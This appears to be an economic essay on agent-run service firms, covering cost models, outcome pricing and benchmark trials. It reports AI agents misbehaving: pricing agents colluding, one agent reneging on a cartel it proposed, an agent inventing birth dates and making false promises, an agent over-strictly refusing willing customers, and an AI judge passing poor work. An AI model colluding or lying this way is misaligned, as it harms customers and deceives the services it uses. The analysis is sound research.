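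Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that returned to human staff. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 people, and by 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting that headcount had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000, according to Gizmodo.

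In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). The company began hiring so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which support staff log in and work remotely, which Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type of setup".

Klarna's retreat was limited. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "still AI-first" and would still leave most vacancies unfilled. Siemiatkowski later said that the change didn't necessarily mean mass rehiring, ITPro reported. According to Sacra, by early 2026 Klarna estimated that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time human agents, and the company was using AI for easy questions and keeping people for important customers.

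Klarna's experience therefore supports using agents for routine support, but not relying on them alone. It is weaker evidence about whether people will choose an agent-run firm, because Klarna's customers were choosing a way to pay for their shopping, and most of them probably gave no thought to who would answer their complaints. Someone who hires an agent-run accountant makes that choice directly and may be more cautious, or may set aside their worries because of the price.

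### Firms A, B and C

Proponents usually compare a firm full of people with a firm full of agents, but a firm can also have a person in charge of agents. Among translation bureaus, for example, firm A might have human translators, firm B one person who directs agents, and firm C only agents. Firm B is still human-run, although agents do all the translating.

The earlier figures for the bureau did not include management pay. If firms A and B each employ a director at $120,000 a year and handle 6,000 jobs a year, the director adds $20 to the cost of each job.

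| Cost per accepted job | Firm A: human staff | Firm B: one director, agents | Firm C: agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the work | $80 | $10 | $10 |
| Winning the customer | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Faulty jobs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Other fixed costs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Human direction | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Total | $180 | $110 | $90 |

Firm C is $90 cheaper than firm A, but $70 of that saving comes from replacing translators, which firm B also does. Firm C's only saving over firm B is that it doesn't pay a director.

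Nearly everything in Dwarkesh's essay also applies to firm B. A human director can copy a good agent, run a thousand of them, give them an AI manager and let them pool what they know. The essay is right that no human chief executive can follow everything that happens in a large company. But firm B's agents can read everything even if its director doesn't, and she needs to make only the decisions that she makes better than they do.

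An existing firm A may be slow to turn into firm B. BCG mentions rigid planning cycles, departments that don't talk to each other and resistance to change. A firm that dismisses its translators may also owe them severance pay. An agent-run newcomer could win a good deal of business in the meantime. But a new firm B can open as quickly as a new firm C, since it needs only one more person.

Established firms also have advantages that agents can't copy. Oliver Wyman lists proprietary data, trusted relationships and a place in the client's daily work, and argues that a firm with these may get more out of AI than a generic tool does. Dwarkesh similarly argues in his essay that if anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's main protection becomes its industry-specific knowledge and data. For example, a bureau that has translated a hospital's leaflets for twenty years has a glossary of approved terms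 that a start-up would have to guess at.

Service firms also compete with their own customers. Oliver Wyman expects some clients to bring work in-house once AI lets their own staff do more of it. A customer who can get an acceptable translation from a chatbot may not need firm A, B or C, however little they charge.

So the premise that human-run rivals can't match the price is false for any rival willing to become firm B. Firm C's remaining advantage is its lower cost of direction, and the size of that advantage depends heavily on how many jobs share the cost.

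| Jobs a year | Human direction per job |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120 |
| 6,000 | $20 |
| 12,000 | $10 |
| 100,000 | $1.20 |

At 1,000 jobs a year, firm C could charge $100 less than firm B and still come out ahead. At 100,000 jobs a year, the price difference would be too small to make many customers switch.

Even the $120 is probably too high, because a small company doesn't need a full-time director. A firm with 1,000 jobs a year gets about four each working day. If directing it takes one day a week, one person could direct five such firms, and each would pay $24,000 a year, or $24 a job. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming years, many companies eventually have no human managers, only a human board of directors. That arrangement would cost even less.

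Firm C also has to pay for the computing that replaces its director, because its agents use tokens to review the accounts, choose between plans and check one another's work. Dwarkesh expects computing to be most worth buying for the chief executive's role, and suggests that a company of Google's size might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on it. A translation bureau would spend much less, but anything it spends beyond firm B's computing bill reduces the saving.

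### How many errors a director has to prevent

In the table of the three firms, B and C have the same losses from faulty jobs, which assumes that the director never prevents a faulty job. If the director only added costs, the firm would find it easy to do without one.

Let D be the yearly cost of direction, N the number of jobs a year, L the loss from a faulty job, and p the share of jobs on which the director prevents a fault that the agents would have missed. Direction pays for itself when

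p × N × L > D

A director who costs $120,000 a year must prevent 240 faults a year to break even if each fault costs the firm $500. That number is the same for a firm of any size, but it equals 24% of jobs at a firm with 1,000 jobs a year, 4% at one with 6,000 and 0.24% at one with 100,000. If a fault costs $5,000, as it might in a translated contract, the director needs to prevent only 24 a year. If it costs $50, she needs to prevent 2,400, which is impossible at a firm with 1,000 jobs.

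In the worked example, one delivered job in fifty was faulty. A bureau with 6,000 jobs a year would have only 120 faults, so even preventing all of them would not save enough to cover a full-time director's salary. At 12,000 jobs she would have to prevent every fault to cover it, and at 100,000 jobs she would have to prevent about one in eight of the 2,000 faults. On these figures, firm C has lower costs than firm B when both are small, but firm B can have lower costs when both are large.

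The director does much better by finding the causes of faults than by reading finished jobs at random. At ten minutes each, she can read 12,000 jobs in a 2,000-hour year. One in fifty is faulty, so she finds 240, which exactly covers her pay. A bigger firm would need more directors to read more jobs, and they too would only break even. But if she finds that the agents keep reading 3/4 as 3 April when the customer means March 4, one correction to their instructions prevents the error in every later job, and the value of that correction grows with the size of the firm.

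Copying is a weakness when work needs checking, because a thousand copies of one agent may all misread the same date and approve one another's work. Human translators make different mistakes, and some will notice a colleague's. An outside reviewer is more likely to notice the agents' error, though a different AI model might do this as well as a person.

Rare, large errors can by themselves determine whether running a firm with agents saves money. Suppose a firm with 100,000 jobs a year charges $150, and an agent changes the price to $15 by mistake. The firm takes about 274 orders a day and loses $135 on each, or roughly $37,000 a day. If the agents don't notice for four days, the mistake costs more than the director's annual salary. A simple rule against sudden price changes would also prevent this, but somebody has to think of it beforehand, and there will be other mistakes that nobody anticipated.

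One fault in fifty is also an optimistic figure for difficult work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, an agent that opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. The center calibrated it on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was below standard. For Opus 4.8, the share was at least 55%. A firm C that relied on such a judge would deliver mostly bad work while its records showed that every job had passed. At those rates, even a firm with 1,000 jobs a year would benefit from a director who could tell good work from bad, or from selling a different service instead.

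The Center says this is because checking a project takes the same skills as doing it. The judge had to open the 3D model and look at it to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake, and agents were still weak at operating the software needed to do that. The gap may be smaller for text and code, which agents can inspect more easily.

Some orders also fail outright without human help. If firm C gives up on an order after three attempts, it loses the customer and the $75 it has spent, $15 on attempts and checks and $60 on advertising. About 1,600 abandoned orders a year, a little over a quarter of 6,000, would cost it as much as firm B's director.

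All of this counts only the errors that a person would catch and agents would not. In the Center's tests, results improved when a separate critic agent reviewed each project and sent it back for changes. Human directors also make mistakes, such as approving bad work or overruling an agent that was right. As agents get better at checking, the director will prevent fewer faults, and firm C's advantage will approach her full salary, which for a large firm is still only about a dollar a job.

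Dwarkesh warns in his essay that AI chief executives would know everything about the business while its shareholders knew roughly nothing. An owner might pay $1.20 a job for a director just to have someone inside the company who can tell whether the agents are still working for its owners.

### When speed is worth paying for

Proponents can reply that a director adds delay as well as salary costs, because agents have to wait for her. BCG expects AI-only firms to set strategy weekly instead of annually and to carry out each decision at once. It notes that some insurers relying heavily on AI already report processing claims more than fifty times faster.

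Firm B can match much of this speed. The director can let agents settle any claim under $1,000 or quote for any job under ten pages, so that only the exceptions wait for her. Any firm can also buy faster computing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 will run 2.5 times as fast for double the price. That would raise the bureau's inference cost from $8 to $16 a job, whether or not it has a director.

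Having to wait for customers limits how much a small firm gains from making strategy decisions faster. Suppose 2% of visitors to the bureau's website place an order, and an agent is testing whether a new page would raise this to 3%. It needs to show each version to about 4,000 people to be reasonably confident of the answer. At 200 visitors a day, the test takes 40 days, and waiting until the next morning for a director to approve the winning page adds one more.

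Firm C has a clearer advantage when exceptions arrive at night. One director works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so round-the-clock cover takes just over four people and costs about $500,000 a year. That comes to $84 a job at 6,000 jobs a year, and about $5 at 100,000. If firm B is small, it can't afford this, so its customers wait until morning.

The wait doesn't matter for many services, such as preparing a tax return or building a wedding website weeks before it is needed. It matters more to a family that needs a funeral programme by noon, or to a traveller whose flight home has just been cancelled. An online shop that takes $1,000 an hour loses $8,000 if its website fails at midnight and the person who can authorise the repair wakes up at eight.

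Mistakes also tend to be expensive in emergencies. An agent that restores the shop's website from the wrong backup could erase a week of orders, which might be worse than waiting for somebody to wake up. Doing without a director makes most sense when delay is costly and a mistake is easy to undo, such as when an agent rebooks a refundable hotel room or corrects a misspelt name before the file goes to the printer.

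## How the services are priced and who keeps the saving

If an agent translates a document in six minutes, a bureau that bills by the hour loses most of its income. Suppose the human-run bureau in the earlier example charges $80 an hour and takes two hours, so the customer pays $160. At the same rate, the agent-run bureau would earn $8 for six minutes, less than the $10 it costs to produce the work. To recover the full $90 cost of the job, it would have to charge $900 an hour. Few customers would accept that rate, even though they would pay $70 less than before.

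Hourly billing works reasonably well for human work because most of the seller's cost is paying people for their hours, and the customer has some idea how long a job should take. An agent's running time is a poor guide to its cost, since one six-minute run may use many times as many tokens as another, and a company can run twenty agents at once.

### Four ways to charge

| Price is charged | What earns the seller more | Who bears the cost of failure |
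|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Taking longer | The customer |
| By user account | Signing up more staff | The customer |
| By task | Attempting more tasks | The customer |
| By outcome | Succeeding more often, or counting more things as success | Partly the seller |

Business software companies usually charge a monthly fee for each employee with an account. This suits a tool that people use, but not an agent that replaces them. If a support department pays $100 a month for each of 50 people, and the software then does the work of 40 of them, the monthly bill falls from $5,000 to $1,000 while the seller's computing costs rise.

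Charging by the task solves that problem, but the customer also pays for failures. Aisling O'Reilly leads pricing for Fin, an agent that answers customer-support questions for other businesses. She says in Stripe's *Pricing AI products* that if Fin charged businesses for every conversation, even when it failed, "you'd essentially be asking them to pay twice", once for the agent and once for the person who takes over.

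A seller can also charge what the AI model costs plus a margin. Fin's managers disliked this because it leads to arguments about how large the margin should be. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, they explain that outcome pricing, which charges for a result, avoids or at least delays that argument. Under outcome pricing, the buyer also doesn't learn how much of the price is profit.

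Buyers seem to like outcome pricing. Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* reports that no buyer in the company's research preferred paying for activity. Intercom was selling outcome pricing at the time, but the finding is plausible because most people would rather not pay for failed work.

### The margin on a resolved query

Fin charges $0.99 for each query it resolves. A company that uses it with another firm's help-desk software pays at least $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, according to Fin's price list. If Fin resolves only five queries in a month, the company pays $9.80 for each, so the company still bears the risk of having few queries.

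The seller's margin on a resolution is

P − c/s

where P is the fee, c is the cost of handling one query, and s is the share of queries resolved. As in the earlier cost formula, each success has to pay for some failures, but here a failed query goes to the client's staff instead of back to the agent.

Fin resolves 76% of support queries, according to BriefGlance's *Salesforce to Acquire Fin for $3.6 Billion, Expanding AI Agent Capabilities*. Suppose each query costs Fin 30 cents in computing, whether or not Fin resolves it. The margin per resolved query is then $0.99 − $0.30/0.76, or about 60 cents. Suppose also that the client's staff earn $20 an hour and take 15 minutes per query, so each query they handle costs $5. The next table shows what happens to 100 queries, which would cost the client $500 without Fin.

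| Queries resolved | Fin's revenue | Fin's computing cost | Fin's margin | Client's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $89.10 | $30 | $59.10 | $139.10 |
| 76 | $75.24 | $30 | $45.24 | $195.24 |
| 50 | $49.50 | $30 | $19.50 | $299.50 |
| 30 | $29.70 | $30 | −$0.30 | $379.70 |

Fin loses money if it resolves fewer than about 30 queries in 100, so it has a strong reason to avoid clients whose questions it can't answer. But outcome pricing still leaves the client with much of the risk. If Fin resolves 50 queries in 100 instead of 76, it loses about $26 and the client loses $104, because the client's staff have to answer the extra 26 queries.

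The client's cost also depends on what counts as a resolution. Fin counts one when the customer confirms that the answer helped or doesn't reply for 24 hours after an answer. The client can therefore pay 99 cents for a customer who gave up in annoyance. If 10 of the 76 did so, the client would effectively pay $1.14 for each of the other 66. If all ten then phoned the support desk, their calls would cost another $50.

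Fin's rules limit what it charges for. It doesn't charge when the customer asks for a person, or when it detects frustration and hands the conversation over. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026), written by a competitor, objects that the seller controls the definition of success. The objection is fair for customers who leave without saying whether they were helped.

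The incentive is stronger in sales. Fin charges $9.99 for finding a suitable potential buyer and $0.99 for ruling one out, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. The client writes the criteria, but Fin applies them, and it earns about ten times as much for accepting a buyer as for rejecting one.

### What AI-delivered services charge

Fin's rivals charge from about half to one and a half times Fin's price. Zendesk charges $1.50 per resolution, according to My AskAI. A smaller seller, Fini, has advertised both $0.49 and $0.69, the second with a minimum bill of $1,799 a month, according to eesel AI's *Fini AI pricing 2026*. Under that minimum, a client with fewer than about 2,600 resolutions a month would pay more than $0.69 for each.

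Garfield AI, an English law firm, helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a claim, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*. Filing the claim costs £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*. The prices for human work below are estimates based on rates of $20 an hour for a support worker and £200 an hour for a solicitor.

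| Service | AI-delivered price | Estimated cost of a person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a support query | $0.49 to $1.50 | $5 (15 minutes) |
| Letter before action | £7.50 | £100 (half an hour) |
| Filing a small claim | £50 | £400 (two hours) |

In 2026 Garfield won its first court case, for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance personnel consultant whose client owed her £7,000. The judge awarded the full sum after a three-hour hearing, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* reports that Camal Taquidir had spent about £400. A solicitor at £200 an hour would have cost £600 for the hearing alone, and the winner of a small claim in England usually can't recover a lawyer's fees from the loser.

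Garfield has processed more than 600 claims and recovered about £500,000, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. That averages about £830 a claim, roughly the price of four or five hours of a solicitor's time, and many of these creditors would probably have written off the debt without Garfield. Law firms use it too, and Legal Futures reports that 60% of those firms were chasing their own unpaid bills. Customers like these, who can pay £7.50 for a Garfield letter, would often not have sent one otherwise, so Garfield adds new business as well as taking some from human lawyers.

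Garfield and Fin both sell an agent's work, but people founded and direct them. Garfield's founders are Philip Young, a former litigator who is its chief executive, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Garfield had five employees when the regulator authorised it in 2025, the Law Gazette reported. The software company Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, formerly called Intercom, in September 2026 (Salesforce (2026)). The two firms' prices therefore show what an agent's work can sell for, but not how much removing the directors would save.

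### When a lower cost becomes a lower price

In the Bertrand model, a standard economic model of price competition, two firms sell the same thing and each sets a price. Every customer buys from the cheaper firm, so the price falls to marginal cost.

Suppose two agent-run translation bureaus share 1,000 jobs a month. Each job costs $90, made up of $80 in marginal costs and $10 in fixed costs. If both charge $160, each does 500 jobs and earns $40,000 above its marginal costs. If one cuts its price to $159, it gets all 1,000 jobs and earns $79,000. The other can then win the jobs back by charging $158, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $80. At that price neither bureau can pay its fixed costs of $5,000 a month, so one of them has to close or offer a different service.

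This works only if the cheaper bureau has room for all 1,000 jobs. A bureau whose translators are fully booked gains nothing by undercutting a rival, but an agent-run bureau can usually take on more jobs by starting more copies of its agent. Agents therefore bring service markets closer to Bertrand's model.

Customers get most of the saving only when a second low-cost bureau opens. If the agent-run bureau's only rival employs people and has a marginal cost of $150, the agent-run bureau can take every customer by charging $149. That saves customers $11 on the old price of $160, and the agent-run bureau's owner keeps the rest. The second low-cost bureau could have one human director and a staff of agents, as the earlier comparison of firms A, B and C showed.

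Real services are also seldom identical, and changing suppliers can cost money. Suppose a hospital orders ten translations a year and would have to spend $300 to move its glossary of approved terms to a new bureau. Its current bureau can charge up to $30 more per job before switching would pay for itself within a year. Oliver Wyman notes that switching costs can keep work with an outside supplier even when the client could do it in-house, and expects price pressure to be worst for firms that are neither cheap nor distinctive. Licensing also limits competition, since a newcomer with a good model must still be licensed to offer regulated legal services.

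The price of a service can depend on how much customers trust the provider. In *When Will We Pay a Premium for AI Labor?* (2025), the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that AI agents typically cost 70% to 80% less than people, even where they did better work. One of his explanations is that managers who buy a new technology want compensation for the risk that it fails. Another is that some customers will pay extra to talk to a person. Part of such a discount therefore compensates customers for giving up some reassurance, rather than passing on the seller's savings.

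Fin's price suggests that competition has been weak so far. Intercom charged 99 cents per resolution when it launched Fin in 2023, and the price was the same in October 2026, according to *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?* (Abbas, 2026). Over those three years, the price of a given level of AI performance fell steeply. Fin probably does more work per query than in 2023, so its costs may have fallen by less, but Intercom has not passed on any of the reduction in its listed price.

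### Who keeps the $70

Replacing the translator cuts the cost of a job from $160 to $90. In each row of the next table, a different party keeps the whole $70 saving.

| What happens | Price | Winning the customer | Inference | Other costs | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals leave prices alone | $160 | $60 | $8 | $22 | $70 |
| Rivals cut prices | $90 | $60 | $8 | $22 | $0 |
| Rivals bid for advertising | $160 | $130 | $8 | $22 | $0 |
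| The model's developer raises its price | $160 | $60 | $78 | $22 | $0 |

In the third row, customers pay as much as ever and the owners still earn nothing. A bureau that makes $70 on each job can afford to spend more on finding the next customer, and so can its rivals. If they all bid for the same ad space beside Google's search results, the cost of winning a customer can rise until it uses up the whole saving. This is a danger for companies that agents start, because they can open in large numbers and most have no regular customers or reputation.

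The developer of the AI model can take the saving only if the bureau cannot switch to another model. Several companies sell models that can translate, and anyone can download others, so a developer that charged $78 for this job would lose the customer. A business that needs the best model has less bargaining power.

Over a simulated year of running vending machines, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428 and used $104 of inference, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The stronger GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,515 and used $810. An owner who switched from Sol to Astra would earn about $1,087 more, of which $706 would go to OpenAI for inference.

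Developers also get paid when the business fails. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with real money in which seven agents spent about $2,800 on inference and sold nothing. An advertising platform likewise charges for each click whether or not the visitor buys.

For a time, customers can receive more than the whole saving. Tunguz notes that a start-up may accept lower revenue now in exchange for market share, well-known clients and data that improve its product. Suppose investors put $1 million into an agent-run bureau that charges $60 for a job costing $90. At 500 jobs a month it loses $15,000 a month, so the money lasts more than five years. A human-run rival with a cost of $160 per job may well close before then. When the money runs out, the bureau has to raise its price by at least half, and it may then have fewer competitors.

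A low price is weak evidence of a low cost, because a company may set its price before it knows whether it can cover its costs. According to Stripe, Intercom was betting that it could when it chose to charge by outcome.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high together

The two bureaus could also avoid the price war without discussing it. A bureau that cuts its price to $159 earns an extra $39,000 in the first month. If its rival then charges $80, the first bureau loses the $40,000 a month it used to make, for as long as the price war lasts. So both may do better by leaving the price at $160.

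Quick responses make undercutting even less attractive. If the rival's agent checks prices every hour, the bureau gains only about $54 before the rival responds. Agents that monitor each other closely could therefore keep prices higher than managers who meet once a month could.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would collude on prices. They simulated a market with two firms and gave each firm its own pricing agent. In each of the 300 periods in a run, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. An agent could read the last 100 periods of results and its own notes, but it couldn't message the other agent. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

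Each unit cost the firms $1. The competitive price was $1.47, above cost because the two products differed slightly. A single owner of both firms would have charged $1.92. In 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents typically settled above the competitive price, and some went above $1.92. In February 2026 the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2. The price averaged $1.79 over the last 50 periods, and both prices and profits were 22% above their competitive levels.

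Small differences in the agents' instructions affected prices. Half of the GPT-4 runs used instructions that repeated the emphasis on profit, and the other half used instructions that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher in the runs that repeated the emphasis on profit. When an agent with those instructions competed against one with the other version, the agent told about lower prices charged less and earned more. An owner could therefore gain by giving an agent instructions that encourage price cuts more than a rival's do, which would make high prices harder to sustain.

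Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause. When an agent mentioned a price war in its notes, it nearly always recommended avoiding one. The researchers then returned to an early point in each run and replaced one agent's notes with a warning about price wars. That agent set substantially higher prices afterward, so the notes affected its decisions. The agents also tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases for several periods, as the two bureaus would in a price war.

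The two products in that market were slightly different, which makes high prices easier to keep. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues used identical products in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), so the cheaper seller won every customer. In this market, older pricing algorithms usually ended with prices near marginal cost, though some needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to get there. With one price change an hour, 100,000 periods would take more than eleven years.

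Language models could keep prices high even here, depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices well above cost. When two competing agents each received only a summary and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 periods, their prices fell towards cost. In some markets where the agents had different set-ups, one kept its price high, the other sold just below it, and both stayed above cost. A regulator who read only the agents' instructions could miss this effect, because it also depends on what information the agents receive and how often they set prices.

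Competition law might not cover such behaviour, because the agents never made an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. But owners can't count on ignorance as a defence. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents that can send each other messages sometimes explicitly agree on prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and try to finish with the most money. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the unofficial site Claude World.

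In another game, sellers paid $1.50 for each drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026). This saved customers only a cent on a drink that still cost 64 cents more than the seller had paid. They would have saved more only if the other sellers had responded with further price cuts.

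Andon Labs reports that Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Claude also broke 11 truces in those games, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a plan for each seller to stock different products.

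By contrast, its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in four games in September 2026 and rejected it every time. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Training may explain the change, although the opponents were different too. A business owner can't assume that the next model will also reject collusion, since an earlier improvement did not last. Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier Claude models, but the later Claude Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

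### Are simulated markets too simple?

The simulated markets leave out much of what keeps real prices down. The number of sellers is fixed, so high profits don't attract new ones. A real translation bureau that charged $160 for a $90 job would draw competitors, and agents make it cheaper to start a competing business. Simulated customers can't do the work themselves or ask for a discount, and sellers aren't fined. A model may also act differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

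Prices stayed above the competitive level even when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand or made one firm's product better than the other's. They also cite research by Adams and others, which found that real firms using AI to set prices increased their markups faster than other firms did. Firms with growing power over their prices may be more likely to buy the software, so this finding doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

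Sellers also need to see each other's prices to keep them high together. That is easy with vending machines, or with services such as Fin and Garfield that publish a price list. It is harder with translation bureaus that quote for each document by email. A bureau that loses an order can't tell whether a rival undercut it or the customer decided not to have the document translated.

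## Agents starting businesses with real money

Unlike an agent in a simulated market, an agent that starts a real business has to find its own customers. This was the hard part of Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. The models chose what to sell, so all 15 were founderless companies, although people funded them.

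Faisal lists four rules for the agents: they could not approach strangers to sell to them, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The ban on approaching strangers left an unknown business with few ways to get noticed except advertising, and all 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads.

Many of the businesses sold services. Rescheck Desk, for example, prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, and others offered translations or funeral programmes. Andon Labs gives the sales and losses of each:

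| Model | Business | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| | Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| | Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | $18 |
| | Shack Atlas | 0 | $30 |
| | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | $64 |
| | Jolly Take | 0 | $81 |
| | Gathered Portrait | 0 | $254 |
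| Gemini 4 Neon | ClearLoad | 1 | $265 |
| | Pine & Crew | 0 | $130 |
| | Hearthwish | 0 | $273 |
| | Giltpost | 0 | $303 |
| | DayRun Print | 0 | $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, with combined losses of $2,742 on revenue of $825.91. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business. Fable lost an average of $203 per business, and Neon lost $256.

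These losses exclude the cost of inference, which Faisal notes Andon Labs did not publish. Inference may well have been the largest expense. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial of seven agents, it cost about $400 per agent. At that rate, inference for 15 businesses would have cost about $6,000, more than twice the loss on the leaderboard. This is a rough estimate because the two trials used different models.

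### Why the best seller lost money

Fable made 11 of the 12 sales and took in $697.91, but lost $1,013. It therefore spent about $1,711, an average of $155 per sale, while its revenue averaged $63 per sale.

Most of that money probably went on advertising. Faisal doesn't say how much Fable spent on advertising, but reports that Astra spent $65 per business. Astra had no revenue and lost an average of $89 per business, so it spent about $24 on other things. If Fable's other costs were similar, it spent about $144 on advertising for each sale. The calculations below treat all of Fable's spending as advertising, which slightly overstates the cost per click.

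According to Faisal, 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At that rate, Fable's 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, at roughly $2.64 each. If 4% of those clicks had led to a purchase, Fable would have made 26 sales, and its advertising spending per sale would have fallen from $155 to $66. It would still have lost about $69 in total, because it made only $63 per sale before advertising.

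So a normal conversion rate would have removed nearly all of the loss before inference costs. The five businesses also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Faisal gives revenue of $316 for the permit reports and $338 for the funeral programmes, which leaves less than $44 for the other five sales. The last column of the next table assumes that every business's conversion rate rises by the same proportion.

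| Fable's business | Sales | Revenue per sale | Spending per sale | Spending per sale at typical conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $79 | $113 | $48 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $169 | $421 | $179 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | 5 | $9 | $65 | $28 |
| All five, including Tacky & Bright | 11 | $63 | $155 | $66 |

Only Rescheck Desk would have made money at the typical rate. Better websites were unlikely to make Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow profitable. At $2.64 a click, a business that sells something for $9 has to turn almost 30% of its visitors into buyers just to pay for the clicks. Fable could have worked this out before buying any advertising, since Google estimates click costs for advertisers.

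Rescheck Desk's customers might also return. A builder who needs one permit report will probably need another, while families rarely need a second funeral programme soon after the first. A second order requires no advertising. If each of the four customers had ordered twice, each would have brought in $158, well above the $113 it cost to win each one. The test ended too early to show whether customers would reorder.

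### Why the model that sold nothing came first

A model that left all $5,000 in the bank would have ended up with more money than any of the three. Astra came close to doing this, and concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

The pessimism was justified, at least for those 77 hours. Fable took in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent. But Astra gave up sales that would have added nothing to its costs. Faisal reports that it applied the 24-hour delivery limit too strictly and refused people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was available in time.

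Astra spent too little on advertising for its lack of sales to show that it is bad at selling. It spent about $325 across its five businesses, which would produce two sales on average at Fable's cost per sale. Even at that rate, it would make no sales about one time in eight by chance. Neon's result is harder to attribute to chance, because it spent about $1,410, enough for nine sales at Fable's rate, and made one, for $128.

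An owner who wants to close the business after three days should prefer Astra's $89 loss, but one with a year to spend might prefer Fable's result, which lost $114 more and showed that builders will buy permit reports from a website they have never heard of. Astra's businesses ended with more money but produced almost no information about customers. A ranking by profit over 77 hours does not measure what was learned about customers.

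### False birth dates and unsigned terms

Online services often ask for a date of birth to open an account, and an agent doesn't have one. It can invent one, abandon the account or ask a person for help. Faisal reports that Neon twice entered invented dates. Fable refused to make one up, calling it "a false statement about identity". Neon also promised customers things it did not yet have.

Astra was also cautious about contracts: it would not accept websites' terms of service, and it asked people for help 21 times. If each request took someone ten minutes at $40 an hour, the help would have cost $140, or $28 per business, and raised Astra's average loss to $117, still the smallest of the three. Needing help would be a bigger problem for a business meant to run with nobody available, and identity checks are a bigger obstacle still for a company with no human behind it.

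Neon's approach saved those minutes, but a service that discovers a false birth date may close the account. A business that takes payments, advertises and answers its email through three such accounts could lose all its orders in an afternoon. A 77-hour test would probably end before any of this happened, so it understates the risks of dishonesty. Even so, Neon finished last, while the model that refused to lie about its age made nearly all the sales.

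### How much of the result could be luck

Fable's low conversion rate is unlikely to be bad luck, but the cause is less clear. A business that normally converts 4% of clicks would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of making 11 or fewer sales from 650 clicks. Unlike a typical business, all five of Fable's were new and had no reviews or returning customers, so people starting the same businesses on the same day might also have converted fewer than 4% of clicks. To find out, Andon Labs would need to give some human founders $1,000 each.

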